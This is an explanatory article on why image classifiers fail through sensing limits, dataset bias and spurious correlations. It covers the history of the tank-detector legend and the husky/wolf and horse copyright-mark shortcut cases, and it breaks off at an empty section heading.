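# Why image classifiers fail: sensing limits, dataset bias and spurious correlations

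## How an image classifier learns, and three ways it goes wrong

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, usually with a confidence score. Doctors use classifiers to look for disease in X-rays and retinal photographs, carmakers use them to recognise obstacles, and security firms use them to search camera footage for weapons. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the numbers that make up an image through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers supply labelled examples rather than writing the rules by hand, and an automatic procedure adjusts the arithmetic until most of the answers are correct.

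Such a classifier can score very well in tests and still fail in use, often for one of three reasons. A sensing limit is a loss of information before the classifier runs, caused by glare, darkness, low resolution, a blocked view or a missing kind of sensor. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the images developers collect for training or testing and the images the classifier receives in use. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the collected data but may not hold elsewhere. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. These problems arise without an attacker, unlike adversarial images, which an attacker deliberately alters to make the classifier give a wrong answer, often too slightly for a person to notice.

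### Learning by reducing error

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them, since each pixel needs one value for red, one for green and one for blue. To train a classifier, developers gather many images and label each one, for example "cow" or "camel". The network starts with random values for its adjustable numbers, called weights, so its first answers are random too. The training program takes a small batch of images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct labels. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a slight increase in each weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of rounds, the average loss is small. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

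Nothing in the training procedure refers to cows. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe the developer as wanting a function that gives "cow" for every picture of a cow, whatever the weather or scenery. Training finds some approximation to that function. But infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one training finds. They use an example that is standard in the field. Photographers mostly find cows on pasture and camels in deserts, so a network can greatly reduce its loss by responding to green and yellow, and it then labels a cow on sand as a camel.

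Before training, developers set aside a random part of the collection, and afterwards they measure accuracy on this held-out test set. A network that has memorised its training pictures does badly on the test, but one that responds to grass can still do well, because the random split puts cows on grass into both parts in the same proportion and the colour rule works equally well in each. The test score estimates accuracy on further images from the same source, and gives no guarantee for pictures from a farm in a dry country. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the score to a contract about average performance on images from the same source.

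### The error that no training can remove

For sensing limits there is an exact bound. Let x be the recorded image, with all its pixel values, and let P(y|x) be the share of cases with label y among all the cases in which the camera delivers exactly x. A classifier has only x to go on. Its accuracy on that image therefore cannot exceed the share of the commonest label, and guessing at random does no better. Averaging over all images gives

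lowest achievable error = 1 − E[max over y of P(y|x)],

where E stands for the average over the images that the camera delivers. Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error.

Suppose that a night camera returns a completely black frame 10% of the time, that a pedestrian is present in half of those cases, and that the remaining frames always show whether one is present. The best possible accuracy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, so the lowest achievable error is 5%. A larger network or a million more black frames cannot lower this limit, because black frames with and without a pedestrian give the network identical inputs. Training on them can only teach the network which label is more common among them. Lowering the limit requires changing the input x, with a lamp, an infrared sensor or a second camera.

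The same term appears in accounts of learning that measure everything in bits. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) split the number of bits needed to predict labels into a part that depends on the model and a part that comes from uncertainty in the labels given the image. Training does not change the second part.

For real photographs, nobody knows P(y|x). *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that the ideal predictor exists in theory but cannot be determined from finite data. Researchers can, however, deliberately remove information from a photograph. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on 499 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object classes. The experimenters covered 10%, 50%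 or 100% of the box around the object, had an image generator fill each gap in five different ways, and ran 20 versions of one network on the originals, the masked pictures and the completions. When the whole box is covered, only the object's surroundings remain, so any accuracy above chance comes from context.

A failure in poor light can come from dataset bias rather than a sensing limit, and the two have different remedies. If the pedestrian is faintly visible in the pixels but the network fails because all its training pictures were taken in daytime, training it on night pictures would help.

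### Groups, and what an average hides

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace most spurious correlations to how people select data. Several rules may fit a small dataset. Some combinations of object and setting may be more common than others. Chance can also produce a pattern in a sample that the wider population lacks. So dataset bias often causes spurious correlations, but it can also cause errors without them. For example, a classifier trained on few night pictures may do badly at night.

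To measure reliance on a cue, researchers divide the images into groups. A group contains the images that share both a label and an attribute, for example waterbirds over land in the benchmark called Waterbirds. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. If group g makes up a share π(g) of the images and the classifier is right on a fraction a(g) of them, then

overall accuracy = sum over g of π(g) × a(g), and worst-group accuracy = the smallest a(g).

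Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which weights each group by its share. It pays little for errors in a rare group.

Suppose a classifier relies on the background and is right on 99% of images in the aligned groups, where the background fits the label, and on 60% in the conflicting groups, where it does not. If 95% of the test images are aligned, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 97.05%. If only half are aligned, the same classifier's overall accuracy is 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 79.5%, while its worst-group accuracy is 60% in both cases.

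Now put a second classifier beside it, one that ignores the background and gets 93% of every group right.

| Aligned / conflicting images | Classifier that leans on the background | Classifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 97.05% | 93% |
| 50% / 50% | 79.5% | 93% |
| 5% / 95% | 61.95% | 93% |

The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally. In this example, a developer who picks the model with the higher score on a 95/5 test set gets the worse model for any use where fewer than about 85% of images are aligned. In a 95/5 test set of 1,000 pictures, the evidence against the first classifier is about 20 errors among 50 conflicting images, which is easy to miss unless someone has labelled the backgrounds.

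*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that performance gaps between groups can widen even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, merely because one group is more complex for the network to learn than another.

### Why the simpler cue tends to win

When two cues both predict the label, training tends to favour the simpler one rather than use both, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the standard demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They use the example of sorting white swans from bears. Colour alone gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while shape would handle those too but requires a far more complicated rule. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. One feature may need only one piece, while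 another may need four or six.

Shah and colleagues made images by stacking one small picture on top of another. In the first class, the top half is a handwritten 0 and the bottom half is a car; in the second, the top is a 1 and the bottom is a truck. The digits are easier to tell apart than the vehicles, but a network trained on the vehicles alone still reached 95.4% accuracy. They trained four well-known kinds of network on 50,000 of these pairs, then shuffled one half at a time among the test images so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the vehicles did not affect accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

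In a further experiment with purely numerical data, simplicity bias lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set too. The simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy. When the simple feature was also present, networks relied only on it and reached only about 95%, even after a search over training settings.

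*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) recounts that in a small network, gradients for the weights on a simple feature keep building up in the same direction, while gradients for a complex feature fluctuate. If high values of a feature always mean "swan", every example pushes the weight the same way. If both very high and very low values mean "swan" and middle values mean "bear", the pushes largely cancel, and the simple feature brings the loss down before the network can learn the complex one. Visual prominence also matters. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks first learn the features that vary most across the raw data, which in photographs are often background or colour. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that this kind of availability can outweigh how well a feature predicts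 the label.

It is unclear how far these findings carry over to real photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the extreme results came from semi-synthetic datasets, where it is easy to say what a feature is. The outcome can also be changed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that produces networks that use the vehicles in the digit-and-vehicle test. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), Chang, Wang and Sun studied larger models using CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained on images and text together. They found that a stronger simplicity bias went with better results on images unlike the training set but worse resistance to direct adversarial attacks. So the bias is often useful, as when a network relies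 on the cow's broad outline rather than pixel-level noise.

The account by Marty and colleagues makes room for both outcomes. They treat training as a search for the shortest complete description of the labels. With N training images, the cost of a model p is

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A background rule has a small L and a larger D. A rule based on the animal's shape has a large L and a smaller D. With few images L dominates and the background wins. The shape rule takes over once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If shape costs 20,000 bits more to describe and saves 0.2 bits per image, the switch comes at 100,000 images.

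If the background never misleads in the training set, the shape rule does not reduce the description length per image, and more data of the same kind will not make the model switch to it. The collection needs cows on sand. More data can also do harm if the images carry an intricate mark of their source and the source helps to predict the label. Past a certain N, the shortest description includes that mark, and the model then fails at a new site. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on coloured digits with small watermarks added, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. This test is also semi-synthetic, and L and D are not known for real photographs.

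### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training tends to favour simple cues, but this simplicity bias does not determine the result of every run. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network design, on ImageNet with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

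The copies differed much more on stress tests, which are designed to break one suspected dependency. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its value on the original images. A copy's score on the original images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies picked at random disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The smaller sample would not easily explain all of that increase.

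D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure. If the grass is the best available predictor in the collected data, a model has to use it to get the top score, and every copy will share the defect. In the underspecified case, a good model exists among those that score equally well, but nothing in the procedure favors it. Better selection with a stress test can help with underspecification, while a structural failure calls for different data or a different training objective. The distinction may also explain why all of Shah's networks ignored the vehicles while D'Amour's copies diverged. When one cue is much simpler than the rest, every run learns it, and when several are about equally easy, the random seed determines which one a model learns.

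Recent work has confirmed the basic finding and extended it to individual patients. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, in batches of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, a statistical test found only two models whose accuracy differed significantly from that of the best in their batch. Yet the share of images on which at least some models in a batch gave conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. Sample size explains part of this, since accuracies within one ultrasound batch differed by up to 16% and the test still found no significant difference. Whatever the cause, a clinic that installs one of these models faces the same uncertainty. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and referring the case to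 a doctor when they disagree. This catches arbitrary errors but misses shared ones, because models that all rely on the same shortcut agree.

Evaluators must use stress tests, rather than held-out accuracy, to judge whether a model is credible. This argument has held up since 2020. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) adopts it and tries to work out the smallest test needed to choose between two candidate models.

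### When context is a fair cue

Classifiers can still be right to use context. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) note in *Spawrious* that people use it too, and the bound on sensing explains why they should. If an animal appears only as a brown smudge, the pasture around it makes "cow" more probable, and a classifier that ignores the pasture loses accuracy for no benefit. A cue can be useful even if it doesn't cause what it predicts. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Brighter nights do not raise the sea, but the phase of the moon affects both, so a model could predict the tidal range fairly well from the light at night as long as that relationship holds.

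A cue does harm when its link to the label changes between training and use. A classifier for a fixed camera on one farm may rely on grass indefinitely without harm. The same classifier on a website that receives photographs from everywhere will get some cows wrong, and the number depends on the share of images in which the cue and the label conflict, as the table above shows. Lynch and colleagues consider reliance on the background a problem when the background alone is enough to trigger a label for an object that isn't in the picture. They test for this by reversing the link, so that each breed of dog appears in training mostly against one background and in the test against another.

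Researchers differ more in how they use the word "spurious". In 287 papers, Bell and Wang found that 44% objected to a correlation because it fails to generalise, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, 28% because it is harmful and 18% because a human would not use it. A paper could count under more than one reason. Only 4% used the definition from statistics, that the link is not causal. A changed link is spurious for the first of these reasons. Bell and Wang are right that this reason is incomplete, because no correlation holds in every conceivable collection of images and papers rarely name the collections that matter. For the cow classifier, someone has to say where the photographs will come from before any test can show whether grass is a safe cue.

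## The tank detector story and its sources

For more than thirty years, teachers and researchers have explained spurious correlations with a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each set. It then classifies the other 100 photographs without a mistake. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network does no better than guessing. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

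Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, published this version in 2008 and warned that he had come across the story in several forms without finding an original source. Two people later looked for one. Jeff Kaufman wrote a short blog post, *Detecting Tanks* (2015), and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern compiled a long collection of versions with commentary, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Neither found a first-hand report of the failure.

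### Back to 1992

Yudkowsky's numbers match an earlier version in Fraser (1998), which set the story in the 1980s and had 200 photographs, half of them locked in a vault until training was over. In Fraser's version, the Pentagon was pleased but a little suspicious, so it commissioned a second set of photographs, and the network's answers on those were random. Fraser wrote that the story might be apocryphal but that this hardly mattered, because it illustrated how hard it is to know what a trained network has learned. In 1994, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira had told a version in RISKS, an online digest about computer failures, and asked readers whether it had really happened.

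The story can be traced in print to 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it in an article on the limits of expert systems and neural networks. They called it a "legend" and placed it in the early days of the perceptron, the simple trainable network that Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s. Their version also has the opposite weather, with the tanks in sunshine. Hubert Dreyfus told the story again in nearly the same words in a book published that year. But as Kaufman noticed, he left out the word "legend" there and presented the episode as one of the field's first applications. The book was a revision of one from 1972, which does not contain the story.

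The only earlier sources are a television programme and people's memories. A BBC documentary series broadcast a similar version in November 1991. One of Gwern's readers remembered hearing the story on a master's course in 1990, and another man remembered a version from 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network. Later authors who cite a source mostly cite Dreyfus, who gives none, or someone equally recent.

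People kept repeating the story without a source. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) recounts it, again as possibly apocryphal, while describing how sceptics tried to limit military funding for neural networks by pointing to the networks' failures.

### What the versions disagree on

Gwern collected about twenty versions of the story, and the table compares eight of them. Three are from the Dreyfus brothers, Pereira and Fraser. The other five come from a 2002 computer science lecture at Rice University, an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006), Gordon Rugg's statistics textbook (2007), a 2011 video of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI (2012).

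| Version | When it is set | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Early days of the perceptron | Woods with and without half-hidden tanks | Shadows (tanks in sun) | Researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Pereira | No date | Scenes with and without tanks | Average brightness | The client supplied new images |
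| Fraser | 1980s | Trees with and without hidden tanks | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon commissioned new photographs |
| Rice lecture | Gulf War of 1991 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Flattering publicity shots against fuzzy spy photographs | In a trial, unmanned tanks fired at everything or nothing |
| Hayles | No date | Real tanks and plywood cutouts | Clouds | A third set showed both kinds in one landscape |
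| Rugg | No date | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun against grey winter steppe | A live demonstration to the military failed |
| Minsky | No date | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Total light, from film developed differently | The researchers found out within hours |
| Whitby | No date | A firing range with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows (tanks in the morning) | The network answered "tank" for one that a dune hid completely |

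In Minsky's version, the two sets of photographs differed because of how the film was developed rather than because of the weather. The researchers used one roll for the tanks and another for the empty forest, and every picture in one set came out slightly darker. In the same video, Minsky told a similar story about a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to tell them apart, and the friend checked and agreed. Minsky says where this happened and how he knows about it, but he places the tank story only at "one of our research institutions", without giving names or a year.

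Gwern treats the contradictions, the neat moral and the habit of crediting a friend of a friend as signs of an urban legend. The contradictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because people garble true stories too, but they do show that most of the colourful details must be invented. The lack of a first-hand account is stronger evidence. Kaufman pointed out in 2015 that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to set the record straight. He also found the story suspicious because it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts.

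The story nevertheless appears in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of real failures. *Incident 29* describes it as "potentially apocryphal", in a version where the classifier has to distinguish types of tank, and lists the US government as both the alleged developer and the alleged victim. The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011. According to Gwern's collection, a commenter called the story probably apocryphal on that same day and said that he had been unable to track it down.

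### Overfitting and dataset bias

The versions also describe different kinds of failure, and some tellers do not seem to have noticed. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that do not recur even in other images from the same collection. Yudkowsky describes the extreme case, a network that memorises a separate answer for each of its 100 training photographs. Such a network could only guess on the 100 held-out photographs, and would have a one in 2^100 chance, or about one in 10^30, of getting them all right.

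When the dataset is biased, a classifier that uses weather to detect tanks passes the held-out test, just as the classifier that used grass to detect cows did. It fails only on new photographs in which tanks and weather are no longer correlated.

Yudkowsky, Fraser and the Dreyfus brothers all give internally consistent accounts of dataset bias, in which the network passes on held-out images and fails on new ones. Other versions are muddled. In Andrew Ilachinski's book on cellular automata (2001), the network's performance drops to chance on images from outside its training set, which sounds like overfitting. His explanation is that most of the tanks in the collection stood under heavy cloud or in shadow. Both can be true only if the new images came from a separate shoot, which Ilachinski does not make clear. If they had come from the same collection, the network could have used the weather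 to classify most of them correctly.

Even Fraser's version makes sense only if the Pentagon's photographers worked in mixed weather, a detail he leaves out. If half of the new photographs show tanks, a detector that responds only to weather scores 50% when tanks appear equally often in sun and under cloud. It also scores 50% if all the photographs come from a single day, but then it gives the same answer every time, which nobody would call random.

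Overfitting and the correlation between tanks and weather also need different remedies. More photographs from the same two days would help reduce overfitting, because a network can't memorize a larger set as easily, but the correlation would remain. Two hundred photographs from two days contain only two observations of the weather, however the researchers split them into training and test sets. To remove the correlation, they would have to photograph the forest with and without tanks on each of several days.

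Whether or not the tank story is true, the mistake it describes does occur. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who made it in a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box, and therefore one class, at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol changed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advises randomising the order of the photographs even when you have no idea what might go wrong.

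### The tank project at Philco

In 2017 a reader of *Detecting Tanks* pointed Kaufman to *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964). Kaufman then withdrew his argument that nobody could have attempted a tank detector until the 1980s. Kanal and Randall worked at the electronics company Philco and wanted to detect complex targets in aerial photographs. The first level of their classifier made many small decisions, each about features in one local area of the image, and the second level weighed those decisions together. They calculated the weights directly from the statistics of sample images, rather than learning them by repeated correction as a perceptron does.

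Laveen Kanal recalled the project in a 1991 foreword, which Gwern quotes. The targets were tanks and the sponsor was a US Army agency. Kanal does not mention a failure. He says the method worked well enough that the agency classified the final reports, so the team could not publish its results. The money promised for the next stage then went to a group working on optical filtering.

The other piece of evidence is a February 2013 email to Yudkowsky in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he wrote, he had been at a meeting in Los Angeles where someone described training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture of a field. At the end, Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture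 from a dim one, but he did not mention anyone checking this.

### Why brightness was an unlikely cue

If Fredkin was talking about the Philco system, he was probably wrong, because of what Philco did to its images before classifying them. The system applied an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with those around it. In its usual textbook form it replaces the value f of each pixel with

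L = (sum of the four neighbouring values) − 4f.

L is the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel's own value. On a featureless patch of ground where every pixel has the value 100, L = 400 − 400 = 0. On a brighter day every pixel might have the value 150, and L = 600 − 600 = 0. A pixel on the edge of a dark tank might have a value of 40, with three neighbours at 40 and one at 100, so L = 220 − 160 = 60. If the whole picture becomes brighter by 50, the extra brightness cancels out and L is still 420 − 360 = 60. The system then reduced the picture to pure black and white, so the classifier received something like outlines and had no direct record of how bright the scene had been.

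The Philco group knew this, and wrote in a 1962 preliminary study, quoted by Gwern, that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale". The concern was common at the time. *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* (Duda and Munson, 1967) describes a photographic process that removes the shades of grey from aerial pictures and leaves solid outlines around landscape features.

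This argument has limits. Gwern found the 1964 description of the step hard to follow, so the exact formula may have differed. The cancellation is also exact only if better light adds the same amount to every pixel. If it doubles every value instead, the edge in the example gives 120 rather than 60, and a cut-off at 100 would detect it only on the bright day. Sunshine also casts shadows, which have their own edges. The Laplacian is therefore good evidence against Fredkin's cue, average brightness, but weaker evidence against the shadows in the Dreyfus version. Gwern adds that the photographs seem to come from low altitude, with no clouds in view and similar lighting throughout. If so, there was little difference in weather to learn from.

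Neither the paper nor Kanal's foreword mentions a later test on newly collected photographs. Without one, we can't conclude much from the absence of a reported failure, because a classifier that relied on dataset bias would have done just as well on the original photographs.

### How much of the reconstruction is conjecture

In Gwern's reconstruction, Fredkin heard Kanal and Randall speak some time between 1960 and 1963, and they could not answer his criticism on the spot. People in the audience found it a good point and repeated it, and after enough retellings the possible flaw was described as a real one. The Army's secrecy prevented the Philco team from publishing anything that might have corrected the rumour. Gwern suggests that tellers then added an account of how someone found the flaw, because the story needed one, and that a version eventually reached Dreyfus, who set it down in print.

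The story is plausible, but documents support only parts of it: the Philco project, the classified reports, the printed versions from 1992 onwards, and Fredkin's memory of something he said fifty years before. Nothing shows that Fredkin and Kanal were ever in the same room. Fredkin's memory of someone training a random net also fits the story badly, because it sounds more like Rosenblatt's perceptron, with its partly random wiring, than like a system whose designers worked out the weights from statistics. He may have used the wrong word after so long.

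Gwern considers whether another Army project lies behind the story, but objects that such projects should have left reports that would be public by now. Some did leave public reports. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) found from declassified CIA files that the agency's photo-interpretation centre had tried to turn the perceptron into a working tool between 1963 and 1966. A contract document from January 1966 lists rival systems, including a Tactical Target Recognizer for the Army and a Stanford machine called Minos II for the Army's Fort Monmouth.

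Another declassified report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), describes a classifier trained to separate tanks and other targets from plain background. Its weights started at zero, and the program adjusted them after each mistake until it made none on the training samples. Most of the experiments then tested it on shifted or rotated copies of the same images, which was reasonable because the project aimed to find out whether moving a target in the frame changed the error rate. But such tests cannot reveal overfitting or a difference in weather between the tank pictures and the rest. They would therefore have missed the problem in the tank story, although nothing in the report suggests that this classifier had it.

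Gwern writes in the summary that the tank story "probably never happened", but in the main text calls it "definitely not real" as usually told. The more cautious verdict fits the evidence better. The Pentagon's second set of photographs and the tanks that fired at everything have no known source. If Fredkin's memory is sound, there very likely was a recogniser that someone in the 1960s suspected of measuring brightness. It is unknown whether that suspicion was ever correct. For the Philco system, the best place to check would be the final reports that the Army classified.

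## The husky and wolf classifier, and what explanation tools can find

Another famous example of a spurious correlation is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Unlike the tank story, this example has a clear source. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built the classifier to test LIME, their tool for explaining a model's answers.

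### A classifier built to fail

The researchers chose 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image network Google had already trained, and fitted a simple classifier to the output of one of its early layers. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

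The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that had contributed most to the classifier's answer. Three evaluators judged by majority vote whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

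| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused much of this large change. But no control group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some students may have looked harder the second time. The students also never saw explanations of a sound classifier, which might have lowered their trust too. The snow was fairly easy to spot, since 12 students had suspected it from the ten pictures alone.

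### How LIME works

LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible. Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of a picture x as

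ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L = sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for a copy, z′ is the list of visible patches, and g is a linear model. The linear model adds up one number per visible patch. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short by ruling out any g that uses more than a chosen number of patches.

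Suppose a picture of a husky has three patches, showing the animal, some trees and the snow, and the classifier gives these scores.

| Visible patches | Score for "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Animal, trees, snow | 0.95 |
| Trees, snow | 0.90 |
| Animal, snow | 0.95 |
| Animal, trees | 0.15 |
| Trees | 0.10 |

The model g = 0.10 + 0.05 × animal + 0 × trees + 0.80 × snow matches every row. Each word is 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the constant 0.10 is the score of an all-grey picture. LIME would highlight the snow because its weight is the largest.

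Real classifiers rarely fit a linear model so neatly. Suppose the snow fills two patches, and the score is 0.9 if either is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding one snow patch doesn't change the score, but hiding both lowers it to 0.1, and no linear model can match that pattern. If all possible copies count equally, the best fit gives each snow patch an effect of 0.4 and predicts a score of 1.1 for the full picture, although a probability can't exceed 1. If a copy's weight halves with each hidden patch, each snow patch's effect is about 0.27. The explanation highlights the snow either way, but the size of the effect depends on how the user chooses to weight the copies.

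Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits. They also point out that hiding patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

### How the experiment became an accident

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to reproduce a problem that can arise when people collect data, and they wrote, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". Later authors often leave this out. For example, Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, describe a "Husky vs. Wolf" dataset on which early models were highly accurate and often beat human experts. They say the models then did badly on new images, and explanation tools revealed that most of the wolves had been photographed in snow.

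The original experiment included no comparison with experts, no series of early models and no use in the real world. Every wolf in the training set stood in snow because the researchers had picked the pictures that way. Petelin and Cenikj added details that make the failure more impressive, much as tellers of the tank story did. They use the story only to illustrate their argument about a flawed way of testing models that choose between optimisation algorithms, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

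Other papers add no details of their own to the case, but they don't mention that the flaw was deliberate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite it to show that LIME can reveal a network's reliance on snow. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list it beside a horse classifier whose shortcut was accidental. The omission matters because a planted shortcut can show that people can find one with LIME, but not how often shortcuts arise by accident.

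Ribeiro and colleagues did report an accidental shortcut in the same paper, in a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on new web pages about the two subjects. After the researchers removed many such features by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

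### The copyright mark on the horses

The horse classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object, which researchers used as a benchmark for years. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on it: a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across the picture, and a neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet. The paper reports average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures containing the object above the rest. Over all 20 classes, the network scored 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99%, but on horses they were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

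To find out what each model relied on, they made explanation heatmaps, pictures that mark the image regions that most affected a model's output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through the model. It starts with the output score and divides each unit's share among its inputs:

R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / total input to j) × R_j,

where R is a unit's share of the score and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit holds a share of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. At the end, the shares of all the pixels add up to the original score.

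The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, which had a small copyright mark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that about a fifth of the horse pictures have such a mark, because they come from the same online collection of horse photographs. The marks were in both the training and the test pictures, so using them to identify horses improved the benchmark score.

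Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested this directly by editing pictures. When they removed the mark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, because they changed only the mark and the classifier's output changed with it.

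The mark cannot explain the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures lack it. Many of the pictures without it show riding competitions, where the classifier relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network relied less on such cues for two reasons. The Fisher vector classifier summarises separate areas of the picture, so it can easily use a mark that is always in the same corner. The network had also learned what animals look like from ImageNet before it was trained on these photographs.

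### Sorting heatmaps by computer

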